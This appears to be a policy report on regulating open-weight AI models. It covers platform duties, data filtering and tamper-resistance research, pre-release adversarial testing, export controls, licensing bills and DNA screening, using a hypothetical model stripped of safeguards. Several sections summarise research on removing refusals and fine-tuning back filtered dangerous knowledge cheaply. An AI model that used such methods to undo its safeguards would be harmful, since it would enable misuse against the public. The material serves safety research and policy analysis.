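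California instead requires certain models to mark what they produce. From 1 January 2027, a hosting platform must not knowingly offer a generative AI system that fails to make the disclosures required by state law. The duty covers any website or application that lets Californians download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay (Mayer Brown, 2025). Hugging Face fits that description. The *California AI Transparency Act* requires one of the disclosures, a hidden mark, to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible.

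The disclosures apply to images, video and audio but not to text, as the National Law Review points out, so the rule would not affect Heron. It could affect an image generator whose modifier had disabled the hidden mark. The platform would have to withdraw the generator once it knew the mark was missing, even if it did not know who had removed it.

SB 1000, enacted on 30 September 2026, widened the disclosure duties with immediate effect. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the duties previously applied only to producers of systems with more than a million monthly users. They now cover anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California, with some exemptions. That could include a hobbyist with an invented username. The state would struggle to enforce the duty against the hobbyist, but it could still act against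 a platform that knowingly kept offering the model.

GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the AI company Black Forest Labs objected to an earlier draft of SB 1000, arguing that its provisions on revoking licences conflicted with open-source licences, which are meant to be perpetual and irrevocable. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026) disputed this in a template letter to legislators. The dispute matters little for anonymous modifiers, because a developer can't effectively revoke the licence of someone it can't find, while a platform can take down a file whatever the licence says.

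### A few accounts and many copies

Stripped models are concentrated in a few accounts, so hosting sites seem well placed to restrict access to them. Closing the accounts of the three largest redistributors in the 10a Labs survey could remove more than 4,200 compressed copies. But one of those accounts belongs to the student in Cyprus, and closing it would also delete more than 24,000 ordinary models. Removing individual files would do less damage but take more work.

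Removing a model from one site is less effective when copies exist elsewhere. Many models stripped of their safeguards are already on several platforms, and the move from Civitai to Hugging Face shows how quickly users can save a collection they expect to lose. Removal works best before a new model has spread, but acting that early is hard when stripped versions appear within days of a release.

Closing a prolific account may still be worthwhile because models go out of date. Old copies survive, but someone has to make and compress new stripped models and answer questions about them. A modifier who starts again under a new name loses their followers and download history. This loss matters most to people who publish for attention or paid commissions, and hardly at all to someone who wants to release one dangerous file.

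### Privacy, research and over-removal

If sites verify uploaders, they will hold identity documents from many people who have done nothing wrong. Someone might want to publish a model anonymously because its output criticises a government, or because an employer disapproves of the hobby. Perry and Zarsky acknowledge that American law protects anonymous speech and that European law limits the storage of personal data. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecom companies keep user data for up to two years. Perry and Zarsky propose protecting the databases and letting courts order disclosure only when a claim is likely to succeed. The court requirement limits official access, but it would not stop a thief from breaking into the database.

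Researchers need models with their safeguards removed to measure how well those safeguards work, so a possession offence can make their work a crime. Under the British offence, developers could not lawfully build an abuse-image generator to test whether their own safeguards prevented it. The UK government now has the power to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Established companies and charities may get authorisation. Independent researchers are less likely to, although they often find weaknesses that companies miss.

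Liability also gives sites a reason to remove too much. Suppose a site earns $5 a year from hosting a flagged model and thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model will cost it $1 million in damages. The expected cost is $1,000, so the site will delete the model, even if users get $50,000 of value from it each year. Perry and Zarsky describe the same imbalance in defamation, where a site can be sued for keeping a harmful statement but usually loses nothing by deleting a harmless one.

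Automatic searches would make this worse. If a site had deleted everything that 10a Labs' search first collected, it would have removed more than 5,000 repositories by mistake. Complaints can be just as unreliable. Perry and Zarsky cite evidence that more than a quarter of American copyright takedown notices had a weak legal basis or concerned material that did not infringe copyright.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that legal duties should depend on what each party knows and controls. He points to a California law that required operating-system providers to collect users' ages. After open-source developers objected, legislators revised it to exclude those who distribute software that anyone may copy and change. On that principle, a hosting site should have to remove a file once it has good evidence of what the file does, and a business that runs a model stripped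 of its safeguards for paying customers should have to do considerably more. Neither should be held responsible for what strangers do with copies on their own computers.

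## Can a model be released so that strangers gain little by modifying it?

Only Norvale controls Heron's weights until it publishes them. Whatever it builds into them beforehand reaches everyone who later holds a copy, including greywren, modelbarn and the fraudster with the memory stick, even if nobody ever finds them. If Heron never learned how to grow a virus, every copy will lack that information until someone supplies it.

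A modifier can remove a model's refusals in minutes, and the dangerous knowledge is still there. The developer can instead leave texts on a dangerous subject out of the training data. A modifier then has to find suitable texts and train the model on them, so the protection depends on how much work that takes.

### Leaving knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of models by filtering their training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens of training data. One was trained on the complete data. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list typical of the subject, such as "pathogen", which removed about 8 per cent of the documents. A milder version, used in the last stage of training, sent flagged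 documents to a second program, which kept those it classified as harmless. Even with the second program, filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

The researchers then asked the models questions about viruses and laboratory methods that stand in for dangerous knowledge. On the harder version of the test, where a model can't compare possible answers, the filtered models did no better than guessing. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

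To imitate someone modifying a model, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on scientific texts about the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and 305 million tokens of this training. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles also quickly undid the added safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the subject. A firm that adapts a filtered model is therefore unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

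Someone who wants to restore the filtered knowledge can still do so cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, put the computing cost of one such training run at about $50 for someone who already has the texts. O'Brien and colleagues expect the texts to be harder to obtain. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might take more expertise. But someone needs to assemble it only once, and can then publish it under an invented name for others to use on every filtered model.

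Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering in a field where the missing data is easy to obtain. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for instance, how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers left viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the largest model worse at predicting the effects of viral mutations but barely changed its performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, which are available in public databases, restored the lost performance for about $80 at most. Both the effect of filtering and the cost of reversing it grew with model size.

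Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a stronger method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding false texts about the missing subject, but this often raised their filtered models' test scores.

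Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and also trained the model at regular intervals to get worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model, with about 1 billion weights, needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as a model that was only filtered to match an unfiltered model on medical papers. But that was only 2.1 million tokens, which would take a little over four minutes on the gaming card that greywren might have used. The model continued to do worse on medical questions than the filtered one.

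Users can also give a model the missing information without fine-tuning it. O'Brien and colleagues built 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and their filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject, prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

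It is unclear how much a filtered model with access to many papers would help a novice. Someone who can find the right paper can also read it without a model. Human experts search better than beginners, and models trained on a subject may likewise search better than models that weren't, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

### Partial filtering and skills with two uses

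Strict filtering is easier in an experiment than in a commercial product. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI filtered its training data for hazardous biological material and roughly halved several collections of biology texts. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made the same reduction. After both models were trained to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology tests. The halving had no substantial effect, perhaps because a model can learn most facts from half of the documents that state them. The comparison is loose, since the two models differ in other ways too.

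O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as abusive language or a willingness to comply. Filtering would not have protected the pensioner, since a begging letter takes no special knowledge. Hacking is harder to filter out because a programmer repairing a flaw and a criminal exploiting it need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues list separating such skills as an open problem.

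The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit what strangers could gain by modifying Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material on cyberattacks from training so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. The previous model, K3, had solved 33.3 per cent.

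The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But they cancelled only a sixth of the improvement over K3, reducing the gain from 57.2 points to 47.7. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so the cuts could not remove what K3 had already learned. K3 had learned a good deal, according to a British and American government evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3.1 Pro came within a point of a leading closed model on a programming test, and general programming skill probably makes up for some of the missing material.

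Anyone who wanted a better hacking tool could have chosen a different model. DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, according to Moonshot. If only one developer holds back, its own model is less useful to attackers, but they can still get the ability elsewhere. The 81 per cent is also the score for K3.1 Pro as Moonshot released it, and a modifier could try to train the missing skills back in. Suitable exercises are easy to find, since Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to hack using challenges from public competitions.

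### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a model's weights hard to adapt for harmful purposes. In one approach, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model to misbehave, measures how quickly this works, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt will be slower. Other approaches disrupt the internal patterns that harmful answers depend on.

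Many defences have proved weaker in outside tests than their designers reported. Casper and colleagues write that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. These figures are hard to compare because a single step can use 16 or more examples. O'Brien and colleagues note that TAR, a well-known method, resisted fine-tuning poorly in later tests and also made models less fluent.

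*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against the same nine attacks. Five were versions of a Llama 3 model to which other researchers had added defences. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 settings, as a patient modifier might. It kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10 per cent. The researchers scored responses to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Every model, including the five with added defences, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

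The 10 per cent limit matters because some attacks make a model comply with any request but ruin its ability to give useful answers. If the researchers had counted only refusals, they would have rated such a model as very dangerous.

Hossain and colleagues tested refusals rather than missing knowledge, so their results don't contradict those on filtering. But they suggest that developers should not rely on a defence that only its designers have tested. Most developers don't yet use tamper-resistant safeguards. In a 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found none in the open models it listed from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

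### Testing what a stranger could make

A developer that can't prevent modification can still test before release what it might produce. Wallace and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss for answering unsafe requests until it refused almost none. They then tried to make it as capable as possible by training it on expert biology data with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking challenges. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

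On OpenAI's own tests, the modified model generally did worse than o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. On four biology tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the modified versions had not reached the High level. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

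OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download, and found that on most biology tests another open model scored about as well. Its researchers, Wallace and colleagues, had not fine-tuned the rival models, so they may have overstated how much gpt-oss added. However, using this comparison as a general rule for releases would let abilities rise gradually. If each new open model were 5 per cent more capable than the last, ten releases would raise capability by 63 per cent, although no single developer had added much.

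As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Any developer could at least run the simplest version of this test, which only requires removing the model's refusals.

### Releasing in stages

Publishing the weights is the only step a developer can't undo, so it makes sense to take it last. A developer can first give the model to a few testers and then offer it as a hosted service. Casper and colleagues suggest that a hosted fine-tuning service can be one of these stages. A developer that wants to see realistic misuse will normally leave the training examples unrestricted, so malicious users have little reason to disguise theirs. Users have accounts at this stage, and the developer can still change its release plans.

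Moonshot made K3.1 Pro available through its own services on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November. Twelve days leave little time to discover misuse, investigate it and retrain a model of nearly 3 trillion weights. Someone planning a crime can also use the hosted model harmlessly, or avoid it, until the weights are released.

Developers could publish most of a model and keep a few layers on their own servers, so that nobody could run the whole model without them. But attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing part, at least in the small models that researchers have tested, and constantly exchanging data with the servers slows the model down. Developers can also encrypt a model so that it works only with their help, but current methods handle only tens of millions of weights, and Heron has 8 billion.

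Maiwald and colleagues describe another option, training a model so that its knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small part of the weights. The developer can delete that part from the public version and offer the complete model to trusted users. Virologists, for example, could still use the complete model, but they would have to identify themselves to get it.

### Two possible legal duties

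A law could require developers to test modified versions of a model before they publish its weights. The EU already requires providers to test models with systemic risk, so a regulator could begin by requiring those tests to cover a version with its refusals removed and another fine-tuned for dangerous tasks. The duty would fall on the original developer, so regulators could enforce it without finding greywren.

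Present methods are good enough to support a testing duty. A developer can easily test a version of its model without refusals. Testers can be less sure how capable a modified model can become, because the next modifier may think of a better method, so a worrying result is stronger evidence than a reassuring one. The law would also need to specify how large a budget testers should assume. Few developers could match the millions in OpenAI's scenario, but Hossain and colleagues have published their testing software for anyone to use. Since defences so often fail when outsiders attack them, an independent body should run the tests or at least repeat them. A testing duty would leave open what should follow from a bad result, including whether the state may forbid the release.

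The second possible duty is a required level of tamper resistance, which no one can yet measure reliably. Researchers use different measures, including training steps, tokens, computing and effort. If a law required resistance to 10,000 steps, the models of O'Brien and colleagues might pass, yet someone with the right texts could run those steps for about $50. A developer could also pass by attacking its own model with badly chosen settings. The tests of dangerous knowledge are imperfect too. On the biology test from which O'Brien and colleagues took their questions, always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent, so they had to remove the questions that were easy to guess.

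A minimum cost in dollars would be easier to understand, but anonymous sharing undermines it. Suppose restoring a removed ability costs $50,000. Almost nobody will pay that, but one person who does can share the result with everyone else. The minimum would therefore have to be high enough to stop the most determined and best-funded modifier. None of the methods described here raises the cost nearly that high if the modifier has suitable data.

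A more modest rule would make developers disclose what they filtered and how well the resulting model withstood an independent attack. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. A regulator could compare such a disclosure with the company's training records, and other developers could learn from it which kinds of filtering are worth doing.

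## Should governments restrict the release of the most capable weights?

A test before release can show that a model becomes dangerous once someone removes its safeguards, but the developer may still be free to publish the weights. American lawmakers are considering whether the government should be able to block the release.

Norvale's decision to publish Heron was the last in the chain by a known party, and nobody can reverse it. A government that wants to restrict what strangers can download must therefore act before the company publishes the model. Heron is too small to concern lawmakers, who worry about the most capable models because these might help someone do far more harm than defrauding one pensioner.

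This argument rests on three premises. The first is that so few developers can make such models that an authority can supervise them all. The second is that developers can keep unpublished weights secret. The third is that nobody outside the government's reach will release an equally capable model, which people would download instead.

### The premises in late 2026

The number of developers is still small. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert lists 18 key open-weight releases from only eight companies between February 2023 and August 2026 (Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*). But five of those companies are Chinese, as are all four models he lists for 2026.

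Secrecy is harder to rely on, because thieves can copy weights and rivals can use distillation to copy much of what a model does without having its weights. TechRadar reports that Moonshot is accused of building its open model Kimi K3 partly from the answers of Anthropic's closed Fable 5. In Anthropic's statement on open weights, chief executive Dario Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones, though not level with them. A company may therefore contribute to an open model even if it never publishes its own weights.

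The premise about foreign releases is the weakest. For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

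Ergo scored 323 on the index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, had already been available for almost four weeks. Stopping Amazon from releasing Ergo would have kept little capability from anyone, unless Ergo is unusually good at some dangerous task that a general index doesn't show. Blocking the release of open weights as capable as the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, would have mattered more, because no open model had reached its score of 368.

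Other measures mostly show a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that the best open model trails by six to seven months in cyber abilities. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare their models for tests they can see. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

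On these figures, restricting a model that is ahead of every open rival gives defenders a few months, perhaps more in some fields. How much this helps depends on how fast they can use the time. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months. Amodei expects defence against a new virus to take years even in the best case, so a four-month delay would help much less there.

### Export controls

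Export controls require a licence before anyone sends certain goods, software or technical information abroad, or shares them with foreign nationals at home. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an export control. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Cody, *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality.

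The Next Web describes this as the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips. The government lifted it after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. Cody argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get comparable abilities elsewhere. Anthropic had made the same objection in June, naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one alternative.

Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports a different complaint from the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who co-wrote *Open-Access AI*. He argued that the order showed the government has enormous power over models but no coherent legal standard for using it.

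Anthropic could obey only because it had never published the weights. The episode made downloadable models more attractive. Lawfare reports that users around the world lost trust, and that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open weights so that they could control their own fate.

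American export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* mentions that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended controls to model weights. The rule exempted open-weight models, so a company might have needed a licence to send secret weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them worldwide. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

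Khawam argues that, once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Three candidates remain:

- **Chips.** Fewer advanced chips mean a less capable next model. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, and a crackdown on smuggling.
- **Hosted models.** Their providers can look for customers who send enormous numbers of questions in order to distil a rival.
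- **Firms that run open models for others.** Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on models, which it considers costly and ineffective, but notes that firms providing access to a model are often in the best position to act against misuse.

Chip controls and limits on distillation can weaken or delay the next foreign release, but they don't affect the copy of the current model that a fraudster already has. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, goes further and argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

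### Approval before release

In a licensing system, a developer needs permission before releasing a model, and the authority can refuse. The United States already has a voluntary version, a pre-release review of new frontier models set up by Executive Order 14409. But in August 2026, five Democratic senators called the administration's oversight unpredictable and its standards opaque, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office.

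Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models that would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Independent verification organisations, rather than the government, would evaluate the models. The rival FRONTIER Act also relies on such organisations but sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let the Commerce Secretary block releases that seemed unacceptably dangerous. None of the three would override stronger state laws. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), an earlier Senate draft would have overridden them.

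Hashim and colleagues do not mention any special treatment of open weights in the MONITOR Act. A rule against releasing a model without approval would ordinarily be read to cover publishing its weights, but much depends on how the Act defines release. Biometric Update describes a 2025 Senate bill with clearer wording, which would have prohibited deployment of the largest models, "including open-source release", unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme.

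Open models should face a different test from closed ones, because a regulator can reverse its approval of a hosted model but not the release of open weights. The decision to approve an open model should rest on tests of versions that have been fine-tuned or stripped of their safeguards, as well as the version the developer plans to publish.

Other bills depend even more on the company still controlling its model. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down dangerous models (Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026)). Such an order could stop a company from running its own copy of an open model, but it could not stop other people from running their copies.

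Approval rules also restrict some developers more than others. Amazon would have to wait for permission, while Moonshot could publish from China and risk only its American business. Timing is another problem, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is three to eight times as long as the lags Raschka measured for Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro, although emergency orders would be available almost at once.

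### Bans on particular foreign models

Because approval rules can't easily bind foreign developers, some officials have considered banning their models. The State of AI cites reports from July 2026 that parts of the Trump administration were looking for ways to restrict US access to advanced Chinese open-weight models.

The US government has several tools for this, with different effects. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected it to put some Chinese companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American technology, but would not by itself stop an American from downloading its Kimi K3 model.

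The government can also ban transactions involving a foreign product. In 2024 it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and from updating copies already in use. Antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so the ban affected even customers who wanted to keep it. A similar ban would do less to stop people from using a model they had already downloaded, because the model works without updates.

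Tech Policy Press published an article arguing for a ban on any open model that fails a mandatory safety review, on the grounds that a review without consequences has no force. The article quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. It replies that opponents of gun control make much the same argument about guns. Laws can reduce a danger without eliminating it, but the comparison is weakened by the fact that files are easier to copy than guns.

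Enforcement would be easiest for the largest models, which most people can run only on rented machines. If American computing providers and hosting services stopped offering Kimi K3.1 Pro, many users would lose practical access, though any small models distilled from it would still run on laptops.

A ban could also make the remaining use harder to track. Suppose 10,000 Americans use a foreign model, ten of them for crime, and a ban stops 95 per cent of the lawful users but only half of the criminals. About 9,490 people would lose a useful tool, and five criminals would continue. Those five would get their copies from file-sharing networks or foreign sites that keep fewer records and ignore American court orders. Researchers would also find them harder to track, because the surveys of stripped models counted public pages. A ban might be worth these losses for a model that could help start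 an epidemic, but hardly for one that writes begging letters.

| Instrument | What it controls | When it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Computing power for future models | Before training | Smuggled chips and existing models |
| Export controls on hosted models | Access by foreign nationals | While the provider runs the model | Published weights |
| Approval before release | The decision to publish | Before publication | Stolen weights and developers abroad |
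| Ban on a foreign model | Business use and distribution | After publication | Private copies |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that by September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) recommends subjecting Chinese models to the same mandatory safety testing as any others. Uren reports that Beijing was considering its own export restrictions, which may also reduce the supply of Chinese weights.

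### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The company promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Meanwhile, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two leading American companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including the Trump adviser David Sacks, saw self-interest in the warnings, since sellers of closed models stand to gain from scrutiny of open ones.

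On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir signed an open letter opposing excessive restrictions on open models (Lichtenberg, 2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 organisations as signatories, including Google and OpenAI.

The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They compare open weights to open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve.

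That comparison only partly holds. Programmers can read open-source code, find a flaw and publish a fix that users install. Nobody can read a model's weights in the same way, and a fix to Heron would not reach greywren's version, whose users chose it because it lacked the safeguards.

The signatories have interests too. The State of AI notes that Nvidia would sell more chips if thousands of companies ran their own models, but says this doesn't make the argument wrong. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) asked whether the support was genuine. OpenAI's position is particularly unclear. It signed the letter, but Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, had written that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism". Truth on the Market replied that this misunderstands how markets create value.

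Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called it the most prominent holdout and reported accusations that it was protecting its closed models from competition. In a 27 July statement, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

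Besides the controls on chips, he asked for action against industrial-scale distillation and for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology. He thought tests before release should settle such questions, and that they would have to be global and include China.

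Critics found this inconsistent. The Next Web contrasted it with Anthropic's own complaint in June that restricting its models would not remove the capability from the world. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, questioned how companies that had been sued for training on allegedly pirated books could object to others using their models' answers. It also argued that worrying about China having capable models while selling them to the American government may be sound policy but is not a safety argument.

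A more direct challenge came in October, after Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Mandatory testing does little to protect the public unless the authority can act on a bad result.

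### Benefits and added risk

Much of what researchers know about removing safeguards comes from open models. O'Brien and colleagues could not have published their filtered models for others to attack if the law had required them to keep the weights private, and Hossain and colleagues needed other developers' weights to compare 21 models. Mozilla cites other users of open models, including a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava diseases on phones with no signal. None of these uses requires the most capable weights, so a restriction limited to those weights would not affect them.

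Businesses have more to lose from such a restriction. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index and cost 60 per cent as much. With open weights, companies can also keep confidential data on their own machines, and the June order gave them reason to value a model that no government can switch off. However, companies that leave American providers may come to depend on Chinese ones. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give the weights away to sell the products and services around them.

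A regulator should weigh these benefits against only the risk that a release adds, which depends on what people could already do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 test in which the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. A new open model that can do the same adds little to that danger, but one that could find and exploit unknown flaws far more reliably would add a lot.

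Whether a model's release should be restricted can depend on the baseline used to measure its risk. Suppose that out of every 10,000 people who attempt some attack, 5 succeed using only books and search engines, 10 succeed with the help of existing open models, and 12 would succeed with a new one. The new model adds 2 successes compared with existing open models, but 7 compared with having no open models. Regulators who compare each new model only with those already available will let such increases accumulate.

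The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, published by Representative Trahan's office (2026), partly avoids this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could point to a textbook but not to a rival's model. The drawback is that an authority might block an American release even though an equally capable Chinese model was already available to download.

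Given that drawback, the case for refusing a release is strongest when independent tests find that a modified version would give people a dangerous ability that no open model yet offers. Neither a high score on a general index nor the developer's nationality is enough to justify refusal.

### Free speech

American courts rarely allow prior restraints, such as requirements to get official permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

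Courts have ruled both ways on restrictions on publishing computer code. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of an encryption program's source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights are more like the DVD program than the encryption code, since people publish them mainly so that others can run them. But researchers also study weights, and a court might take that into account.

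In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a lawful permission system must make the censor carry the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period and leave the final decision to a court that rules promptly. Applied to model weights, this would mean published criteria, a deadline and a quick appeal, all of which the June order lacked. A deadline of a few weeks would be tight for evaluators who have to fine-tune a very large model in several ways. Developers could help by handing over the weights well before the planned release, and a regulator that needed longer would have to persuade a judge that the danger justified the delay.

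## What protects people when no one responsible can be found?

Blocking a new release would not recall greywren's stripped version of Heron. But most offenders who use such a copy still need either unpatched software to attack or something from a business, such as synthetic DNA, a website or a bank account. The law can put duties on those businesses even if greywren is never identified. If those duties fail to prevent harm, a fund can still compensate the victim.

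### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories often order custom DNA online from companies that synthesize it. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describe synthesis as the key chokepoint because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. The supplier has to know who its customer is, but not which AI model the customer used, or whether they used one.

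The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of the genetic code, with software verified by the standards agency NIST. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

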